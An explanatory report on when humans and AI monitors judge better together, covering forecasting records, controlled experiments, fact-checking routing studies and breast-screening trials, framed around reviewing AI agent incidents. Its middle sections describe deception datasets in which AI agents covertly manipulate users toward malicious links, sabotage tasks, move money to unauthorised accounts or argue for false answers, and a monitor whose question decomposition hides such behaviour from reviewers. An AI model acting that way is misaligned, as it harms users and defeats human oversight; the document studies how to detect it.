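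In 1975, Einhorn and Hogarth worked out when equal weights predict better than weights fitted by regression, and Robyn Dawes gave an example in 1979. He compared ways of predicting the ratings that graduate students would later receive from their professors. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, compared with 0.38 for a regression tested on new students and 0.48 for equal weights.

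In Dawes's method, people still had to choose the predictors and know whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. A company with 30 labelled incidents could divide the work the same way. Its reviewers could list warning signs, such as an agent deleting logs or asking for a password it does not need, and a program could count how many appear in each transcript. With so few labels, this count might well work better than a model trained from scratch.

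*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) found that managers' forecasts could improve accuracy even after a model had been fitted. The study covered five sets of business forecasts, including catalogue sales and coupon redemptions. In all five, a combination of the model's and the manager's forecasts was more accurate than either alone. The combination explained on average 9 percentage points more of the variance than the better of the two, and a simple 50–50 average did well.

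This seems to contradict the research on clinicians, but a clinician who overrides a formula replaces its answer entirely, while a manager whose forecast gets half the weight can move the result only halfway towards her own view, so a mistaken hunch does less harm. Managers may also have known things that the database didn't contain, like which styles were coming into fashion. And the models were simple ones from 1990 that left much of the variance unexplained, so the managers had room to improve the forecasts.

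### A window for complementarity

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think such gains may not last. In its model, a person estimates an unknown number from her own evidence and an AI's recommendation, and both draw on a common pool of clues. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If a monitor bases its verdict on ten passages in a transcript and the reviewer has already noticed six of them, the overlap is 0.6.

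Amin and colleagues assume that a person advised by an AI shows *correlation neglect*, treating the AI's recommendation as independent of what she already knows and so counting the shared evidence twice. If she knew exactly how her evidence related to the AI's, she could correct for this double counting, and the recommendation would never make her estimate worse.

Double-counting can lead to large errors when the event is rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people, with a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two independent flags raise it to 83%, so the pair can be far more useful than either alone. But if the doctor and the AI always flag the same patients because they react to the same shadow on a scan, the chance is still 6.5% after both flags. A doctor with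 correlation neglect would believe it was 83%. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake when a monitor flags a transcript for the same sentence that alarmed her.

The model measures information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let p be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h that of the person's evidence, a that of the AI's and λ the overlap. With T = p + h + a, the expected squared errors are

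human alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

human with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T².

The last term is the cost of the overlap. The AI improves on the unaided human when

a > (p + h)(2λ − 1),

so if less than half of its information is repetition, even a very weak AI helps. The AI alone becomes better than the human with AI when

a > [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / (4λ).

Complementarity exists only between these two points. The table gives them for p = h = 1, so an AI with a precision of 1 is exactly as well informed as the person.

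| Overlap | AI starts to help the human at | AI alone is better from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | any precision | 2.56 |
| 0.50 | any precision | 1.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 0.75 or more | no window | 1.00 |

As overlap increases, the window narrows from both sides around the point where the human and the AI are equally well informed, and it closes at that point when overlap reaches 0.75. Above 0.75, the company should use the human alone while the AI is weaker and the AI alone once it is stronger, rather than combining them in this way.

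Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way. The second condition matters a great deal because, in their model, a person who correctly combined the AI's information with her own would always add something as long as she had any information the AI lacked. Correlation neglect, which means treating shared evidence as if it were independent, eventually stops people from adding anything. The researchers therefore recommend training people to recognise shared evidence and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already knows. They also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

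People take time to learn to use a machine well, and replacing the machine can undo some of that learning. Amin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and others showing that an update can make an AI more accurate while making the human-AI team less accurate, because people come to rely on the AI too much.

The model also implies a limit on the AI's precision that their conclusion leaves out, because the AI can use only the clues it has access to. Suppose the overlap is 0.25 and half of the person's information comes from places the AI cannot reach, such as a conversation with the engineer who gave the agent its instructions. The other half has a precision of 0.5 and makes up a quarter of all the information available to the AI, so the AI's precision cannot exceed 2. The AI would do better without the person only if its precision were above 2.56, so in this case complementarity is permanent,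 even if the person never stops double-counting.

The model identifies conditions that would have to hold for complementarity to end, but it doesn't show that complementarity must end. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to future work.

### Weather forecasters as a long test

Weather forecasting has the longest record of people working with improving machines. The US National Weather Service has compared its local forecasters with centrally produced guidance since 1966. People wrote that guidance at first, but since the early 1970s statistical equations have produced it by turning the output of physics-based computer models into local forecasts. The forecasters can see the guidance before they issue their own forecasts, so the record compares a human–machine pair with a machine alone. It does not measure how well the forecasters would have done without the guidance.

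*Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) followed these comparisons at 80 stations over 38 years. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues) studied national forecasts up to 2012. For rain, it used the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of heavy rain divided by the sum of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms.

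| Forecast | Machine | Forecasters' advantage over it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum temperature, to 2004 | Official guidance | Persisted throughout |
| Nightly minimum temperature, to 2004 | Official guidance | Very small in summer, shrinking in winter |
| Chance of rain two days ahead, to 2004 | Official guidance | Usually positive, negative in three of the latest seasons |
| An inch of rain in a day, 1993–2012 | Two American models | 20–40%, roughly constant |
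| An inch of rain in a day, 2008–2012 | Leading European model | 5–15%, nearly doubled |
| An inch of rain in a day, 2012 | Corrected blend of many models | None |
| Maximum temperature five to seven days ahead, 2012 | Corrected European ensemble | Negative |

Some of these results suggest that the human contribution does not steadily disappear as models improve. The threat score of the main American global model rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, yet the forecasters kept their lead over it. Novak and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 13 years to reach the forecasters' current score. An earlier study had estimated 14 years for 2001, so the model's lag had shrunk by only about one year in eleven years of improvement.

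The forecasters stayed ahead largely because the models they used improved. Their yearly scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of the two American models, although some of that correlation must come from rain being easier to predict in some years than in others. They also seem to have learned when to depart from the European model, which became available to them in the mid-2000s.

Raw models make systematic errors, such as predicting temperatures that are too high in a particular valley. Software can estimate these errors from past forecasts and remove them, and it can also blend several models. The bottom rows of the table compare the forecasters with models that had been corrected and blended in this way. The forecasters had no measurable advantage for rain, and they did significantly worse than the corrected ensemble for temperatures five to seven days ahead. Much of what they added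 to any single model may therefore have been correction and blending that a program could also do.

The forecasters may also have beaten the raw models partly because they issued their forecasts later. Their rain forecast for the next day came out five hours after the American global model's became available, but only one hour after the corrected blend's. The official guidance in the older record was also not always the best available because, as Dallavalle and Dagostaro explain, the choice depended on which product the verification software collected. When the service switched to a newer model in 2002, the guidance for two to three days ahead improved sharply.

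Weather forecasters seem to be good at recognising "broken legs", the unusual cases where they should override a model. Novak and colleagues found that when forecasters made small changes to the statistical guidance for temperature, they improved it by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F were rare, usually in the right direction, and improved the guidance by about 15%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had found the opposite among clinicians. One possible reason is feedback. The forecasts were for four to seven days ahead, so forecasters learned within about a week whether they were right to override the guidance, whereas clinicians may never find out. A reviewer who dismisses a monitor's flag is usually in the same position as the clinicians. However, the comparison was with ordinary statistical guidance, and Novak and colleagues call for the same test against the best guidance available.

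The National Weather Service has since automated much of its routine work. *An Update on Recent Development with the National Blend of Models* (Levine, Rudack and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the Service routinely used an automated blend of models for forecasts three or more days ahead. The aim was to give forecasters more time to explain hazards to the people who have to act on them.

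Hurricane forecasters lost their lead much more suddenly. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that the official forecasts of storm tracks in 2024 were the most accurate on record at every time range. Google DeepMind introduced a new model the following year. James Franklin, a retired branch chief at the centre, said that models of this kind use no physics and search historical records for patterns that a person could not extract (Michigan Public, 2025). Preliminary figures from Franklin, published in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), showed that the DeepMind model predicted tracks more accurately than the official forecasts and the corrected blends that had been the best automated guidance.

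The National Hurricane Center's forecasters tested the new AI models and began using them as guidance during the 2025 season, as the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes. They could hardly be expected to follow models with no record, so 2026 is a fairer test because they had a season's results to go on. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the DeepMind model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts up to 6 September, which means that forecasters with access to the best model did worse than that model alone.

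The 2026 season was unfinished, however, and forecasters have aims other than accuracy. For instance, they avoid moving a predicted landfall back and forth every six hours. ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting AI emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026) notes that the official forecast was the most consistent from one issue to the next. Still, the hurricane record fits Amin and colleagues' prediction that a strong enough machine will outperform a person who uses it imperfectly.

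Whether complementarity is always temporary therefore depends on which machine the pair is compared with. Forecasters kept their advantage over individual models for decades, and sometimes increased it, but by 2012 they no longer had an advantage over the best automated system of the day for several kinds of forecast. A company should compare its monitor and reviewers together with the best monitor or blend of monitors it could buy now, rather than the monitor it installed two years ago.

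This may happen earlier or later in incident monitoring than the weather record suggests. Forecasters and their models get a correct answer every day from every station, under physical laws that do not change, whereas incident labels are few and go out of date. That should keep the expert ahead of a model trained only on the company's own cases, but not of a pretrained model that is already better than she is when it arrives, as the DeepMind model was. Her remaining advantage would be information the model cannot get. A hurricane forecaster has little of that, since nearly everything she knows about a storm comes from instruments whose readings a computer can also use, but an incident reviewer is better placed if she can telephone the engineer.

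## Controlled experiments on people and models judging together

The weather record doesn't show how well the forecasters would have done without a machine to consult. In controlled experiments, researchers can measure unaided performance by having some people judge cases alone and others judge the same cases with an AI's help. They can also score the AI by itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and drew 370 comparisons from them. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores. This measure is called Hedges' g, and researchers usually treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

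| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
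| The same, creating text or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, pairs showed augmentation but not complementarity. They did achieve complementarity in experiments where people were better than the AI, but fell well short of it where the AI was better. If a pair's score always lay between its members' scores, both of those rows would be negative, so the people who started out ahead must have been selective about which advice they took. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. That is plausible, but the two rows come from different experiments on different tasks, so another difference between the tasks could explain the gap.

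Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely, and almost 98% of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The figure for augmentation may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish favourable comparisons with unaided people more readily than unfavourable ones. They found no such signs for complementarity.

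Few of these experiments can have used a modern language model, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, only months before the search ended. The average of −0.23 also depends on how often the AI outperformed the people. Models have since overtaken people on many more tasks, so the average would probably be lower if researchers reran the same designs with today's models.

We also learn little from the older experiments about other ways of working together. Only three of the 106 divided the task between people and AI in advance, and their average effect of +0.22 could easily be due to chance. Most of the AI systems offered an answer to a multiple-choice question. A language model can also search for evidence and quote it, and it matters a great deal whether people see the evidence or the answer.

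### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tested both routing and assistance on a task that is already part of AI oversight, checking whether a chatbot's statements are true. People and a model each judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The people being tested were crowd workers from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

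The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence.

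| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of several unaided raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with its 280 least confident cases going to unaided raters | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

(The study's appendix gives the raters' majority as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would still leave them behind the AI.)

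People judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the raters' majority on 71.3%, so sending them to people reduced the number of errors by about 30. A later group of raters, who saw the AI's evidence, reached 84.5% accuracy on the same sentences. Overall, the AI alone made about 236 errors and the best arrangement made about 167.

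The pair achieved complementarity even though the AI was clearly more accurate than the people, a condition under which older experiments had mostly failed to achieve it. Routing made this possible, because people who judged all the sentences remained less accurate than the AI even with its help. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above the cut-off, so people could add very little there.

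At the pace raters worked in the study, collecting about five ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take nearly 60 hours, or two hours for every error removed. Raters with evidence were slower but more accurate, and took about an hour and a half per error removed. A manager might gladly spend that long correcting a missed incident but refuse to do so for a false alarm.

The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off by trying many on the same 1,918 sentences, rather than on separate data, so some of the 1.6-point gain from routing may be luck. It is unlikely to be all luck, because routing also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs, and the 62% cut-off worked again with fresh ratings of the same sentences.

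A second doubt is that the labels treated as correct came from people, the trained fact-checkers. If they and the crowd workers missed the same obscure source, the crowd workers would be marked correct for a mistake the AI had avoided. The researchers reviewed some of the labels by hand and judged them very accurate, but even a few errors of this kind would matter on the 280 doubtful sentences.

### Showing evidence or showing verdicts

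The researchers assigned separate groups of raters to ten conditions to find out what help people should get. One group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
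| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The second effect is *over-reliance*, which means following the machine when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. When the AI was wrong, seeing its conclusion lowered people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, a net change from right to wrong in roughly one judgement in six.

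The quotations probably did better by themselves for two reasons. A rater can accept a finished argument with less effort than it would take to check it, but she has to draw her own conclusion if she sees only quotations. The quotations may also be sound when the verdict isn't, because a model can find the right page and then misread it.

Showing people the AI's verdicts is more dangerous when the AI passes them only some of the cases. The AI was wrong on about 8% of the sentences it kept and 40% of those it passed on, so people saw its verdicts where they were least reliable. A company that tested showing verdicts on all its cases might find that they helped, and then show them on the passed-on cases, where they do harm.

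People over-relied on the AI despite several precautions. The instructions warned them that its verdicts could be wrong. Some groups also saw the AI's confidence, which the display labelled as low for sentences like these, but seeing a verdict with its confidence still lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong. Seeing a verdict alone lowered accuracy less, and that fall could have been chance. The researchers then offered other groups a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts over-relied on it as before.

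In another condition, people saw two AI arguments, one claiming that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The arguments didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help either, and overall accuracy was 64.9%. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest, so raters may have ignored the arguments. Showing search results without selected quotations also made little difference, with 68.7% accuracy.

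An incident monitor could follow the same principle by showing a reviewer the commands and log entries it found suspicious, but not its conclusion. But if the reviewer's queue contains only flagged transcripts, she already knows the conclusion. To hide it, the company would have to mix in transcripts that the monitor hadn't flagged.

### What practice changed

The researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. A single unaided rater was right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier raters had been with evidence.

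| Arrangement | Earlier waves | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to unaided raters | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Routing to raters with evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Routing to raters with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | not tested with a majority vote | 88.9% |

Routing still worked, but evidence no longer helped significantly. The fullest display, which included verdicts and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters can presumably find good evidence themselves, so they gain less from the AI's searching, and they have more right answers that following the AI could change to wrong ones.

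Practice may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers drew raters from the same pool, but not necessarily the same individuals, and weaker raters may have dropped out.

The third wave also casts doubt on the 91.3%. The raters behind that figure could have taken part in earlier experiments, while the 89.3% came from the first wave. Some of the two-point difference could therefore come from practice rather than from the evidence. When the researchers tested both arrangements at the same time, on equally practised raters, the difference was 0.2 points. A company with experienced reviewers should expect a difference closer to 0.2 points, though it might still use evidence-only displays when training new reviewers.

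### Nine datasets instead of one

Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers on the DeepMind study, later led a test of the same idea on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), 420 Prolific workers and GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, answered 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the cut-offs and the other 952 to measure the result, which avoids the DeepMind study's problem.

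Three of the datasets concerned deception. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to do something, such as click on a suspicious link. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an office task and may also sabotage it. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for a false answer. People and the model read the transcripts and judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious.

| Dataset | Questions | People's majority | AI | With routing |
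|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts by web search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Understanding long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Very hard academic questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
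| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three about facts and one about science. Routing did no better than the AI alone on everything else, including all three deception datasets.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions (the complementarity region), so a perfect router would have reached 77.8%. The real router achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain. Part of the difficulty was that the AI was usually right when the two disagreed. The joint correctness table and the overall scores imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of the questions, or roughly three-quarters of the disagreements. A router would have had to settle more than that share correctly to improve on the AI's own score.

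Xu and colleagues also separately analyzed 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of these, the people's majority on 35.2%, and the best of the cut-off rules on 41.8%. Perfect routing would have given 53.3%. People as a group were no better than the AI on these questions, and stated confidence did not reliably show which of the two to believe.

Routing may still help on such tasks, despite these results. Xu and colleagues had planned for about 1,500 questions, using the DeepMind result to estimate how many they would need, but only 952 were left for testing after the split. They calculated that an experiment of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only about 5% of the time.

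### Help that did not reach the real question

The same study tested two forms of assistance on the questions answered with the least confidence. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's main answer was right, and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

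Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and people did adopt one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. But their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, so there was no over-reliance by the DeepMind study's test, which is whether people do worse than they would have done unaided. The suggestions were much more helpful for recognising a right answer than for correcting a wrong one, and a company that hopes its reviewers will catch the monitor's mistakes needs help with correcting wrong answers.

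The other method had the AI break each question into about nine smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to a person. It then combined the answers. This improved accuracy on reading comprehension from 37.5% to 62.5%. People answered almost none of the smaller questions in that task, so most of the improvement must have come from the AI breaking the questions down.

The method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The monitoring AI turned this into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and cats. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the monitor wrote 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments and answered them all itself. Nobody was asked whether the behaviour was suspicious. A better prompt might fix this, but when a monitor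 decides which parts of a transcript need human attention, the reviewer may never see suspicious behaviour that the monitor overlooks.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its judgments were correct. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting confidence. With each one, a transcript that the AI judged correctly had a higher confidence score than one it judged wrongly only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce.

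Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property *metacognitive sensitivity*, which differs from calibration. A monitor that gives every verdict 66% confidence and is right 66% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Adjusting the confidence scores afterwards can often fix calibration but usually not sensitivity, because raising or lowering the scores doesn't improve their order.

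Simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a person is right with probability h whether or not the AI is. If the AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, the person could accept the right ones and use her own judgement for the rest. Together they would score

a + (1 − a)h.

If the AI's confidence carried no signal and the person had no other clue to which of them was right, she could do no better than always follow the more accurate one. With AI accuracy a = 0.66 and human accuracy h = 0.55, the pair would be right 85% of the time if the AI's confidence had perfect sensitivity and 66% if it had none. A weaker AI with a = 0.55 and perfect sensitivity would bring the pair to 80%, making it a better partner than the stronger AI with no sensitivity.

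Li and Steyvers extended this to the cases in between and tested it on 110 people. The participants watched dots of four colours move across a screen for three seconds and chose the most common colour. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the right one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five artificial assistants.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
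|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% (none) | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

Sensitivity is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. With the assistant's accuracy fixed at 66%, increasing its sensitivity from none to nearly perfect raised people's accuracy from 67% to 78%. People with the less accurate but highly sensitive assistant did as well, and did better than those with any of the more accurate assistants whose sensitivity was 89% or lower. Li and Steyvers' formula gives about 82% for ideal use of the confidence in the fourth row, so people came fairly close.

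These participants made good use of stated confidence, whereas the DeepMind raters did worse on the AI's mistakes after seeing its verdict and confidence. One difference is that routing had left the DeepMind raters with 280 sentences that all had low confidence, so the figure could hardly help them tell one sentence from another. Another is that the dot-watchers learned the right answer after every trial and could work out what the numbers meant. Incident reviewers seldom get such feedback, so a company shouldn't expect them to learn this on the job.

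The finding about deception also needs some caution, because Xu and colleagues identify SHADE-Arena as the main reason for the missing signal, and the labels in that dataset are questionable. A transcript counted as harmless if the agent finished its official task but did not complete the sabotage. That could include an agent that tried to do harm and failed, which many organisations would record as a hazard, but anyone who called such a transcript suspicious got no credit.

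Sabotage had succeeded in 71 of the dataset's 106 transcripts, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored 67%. On the test portion, the AI scored 57.8% and the human majority vote scored 42.2%. With labels like these, confidence in a sensible judgement could look useless. The result is still a good reason for a company to check its own monitor's confidence before using it for routing, but it doesn't show that confidence is always useless for detecting deception.

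A router may work better if it uses the type of threat instead of confidence. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts at manipulation that the AI missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed things that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI noticed departures from the instructions, such as a wrong amount in a routine payment. But Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns by reading a small number of transcripts after the experiment, and they haven't tested such a router.

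### Why one study found a clear gain

| | DeepMind study | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the routing test | Fact-checking | Eight datasets, three on deception |
| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained for the task | GPT-5-mini, general-purpose |
| AI's lead over the people's majority | 7 points | 19 points |
| People and AI on the AI's least confident cases | 71.3% and 60.5% | 35.2% and 37.7% |
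| Cut-off chosen on | The sentences used for scoring | Separate questions |
| Gain from routing to unaided people | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

The fourth row comes closest to a direct explanation. Routing cases to people helps only if they do better than the AI on those cases. In the DeepMind study they did much better, and in the later study they did slightly worse.

The type of task seems to explain much of this. On the one dataset that resembled the DeepMind task, finding facts by web search, Xu and colleagues also gained 1.6 points, a difference of only three questions. On the questions in that dataset where the AI was least confident, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. Someone with a search engine can often answer a factual question when a model is uncertain. All 12 fact questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single, simple search. People have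 no comparable resource for a reasoning puzzle, or for an agent's long transcript if the transcript is all they can see.

The studies also differ in their models, confidence measures and methods for choosing cut-offs, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. Neither model is close to the strongest now available. A better monitor would leave people fewer mistakes to correct, but it might also be more sensitive, which would make the remaining mistakes easier to find.

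Both studies used crowd workers rather than experts. Xu and colleagues chose workers with experience evaluating AI, but the workers averaged about three minutes per question, even though some questions required reading a whole story or a long transcript. An experienced security engineer with half an hour and access to the company's systems would probably catch more of the AI's mistakes, but it is unknown how many more, and the engineer's time would cost far more.

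The incidents she is looking for would also be much rarer. About two-thirds of the deception transcripts were deceptive, so the crowd workers had little chance to tire of finding nothing, as a reviewer may when only one case in ten thousand is a real incident.

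## Field trials of paired human and machine screening for rare events

Breast screening matches the rarity of real incidents more closely than these experiments do. It finds about six cancers in every 1,000 women screened, and a missed cancer often causes symptoms within a year or two. Counting these *interval cancers* shows how much each screening method missed. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. They discuss doubtful cases with colleagues and recall a woman for further tests if they still suspect cancer.

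### Two large studies of AI in breast screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth at each level, and that the score determined who read it.

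| AI's score | Radiologists reading | What they saw from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The same, with a warning label on the riskiest 1% |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but displayed the marks only after reading the mammogram themselves. They were instructed to recall every woman with the warning label unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Its main effect was to eliminate the second radiologist's reading for more than nine in ten mammograms.

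In PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, two radiologists still read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the AI assisted them. It tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal, and it picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these suspicious mammograms without any hint, and if she found nothing, an alert showed her where to look again. She saw no AI output on the remaining mammograms. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the AI software.

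| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | follow-up pending | follow-up pending |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | two per woman | two per woman |

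(The PRAIM rates are statistically adjusted.)

In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and they recalled only seven more healthy women. The effect on interval cancers is less certain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial does show that interval cancers did not rise by 20% or more, the limit the researchers set in advance.

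Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years after screening, and a few might never have caused harm. All of them raise measured sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity with AI would have been 78.4% even if that group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the group without AI. An incident monitor could likewise raise its measured sensitivity by catching more events that would never have hurt anybody.

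The advantage in detection also grew during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an advantage of 20% for the first 80,033 women, compared with 29% for the whole trial. These figures imply an advantage of more than 50% among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more, but the increase could be chance, because screening found only about 150 cancers in that last group.

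PRAIM is much larger than MASAI but was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" with the AI software and the rest with their usual program. This put too many healthy women in the AI group, and the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for the imbalance. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were higher with AI, not lower. Several checks support the corrected figures, but unlike MASAI's results, they depend on a statistical model to correct for the imbalance. More than half of the additional cancers were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have spread.

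PRAIM's records show what the AI and the radiologists each contributed. When radiologists changed their minds because of an AI alert, they recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, or fewer than three recalls per cancer (though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway). Among mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer.

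Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Almost all of the radiologists' useful work was on the other 40%.

### What people add to the AI

MASAI and PRAIM both compare people using AI with two people working without it. They show impressive augmentation, because most mammograms in MASAI had one human reader instead of two. Neither study measured how the AI would have done alone, so they can't show complementarity.

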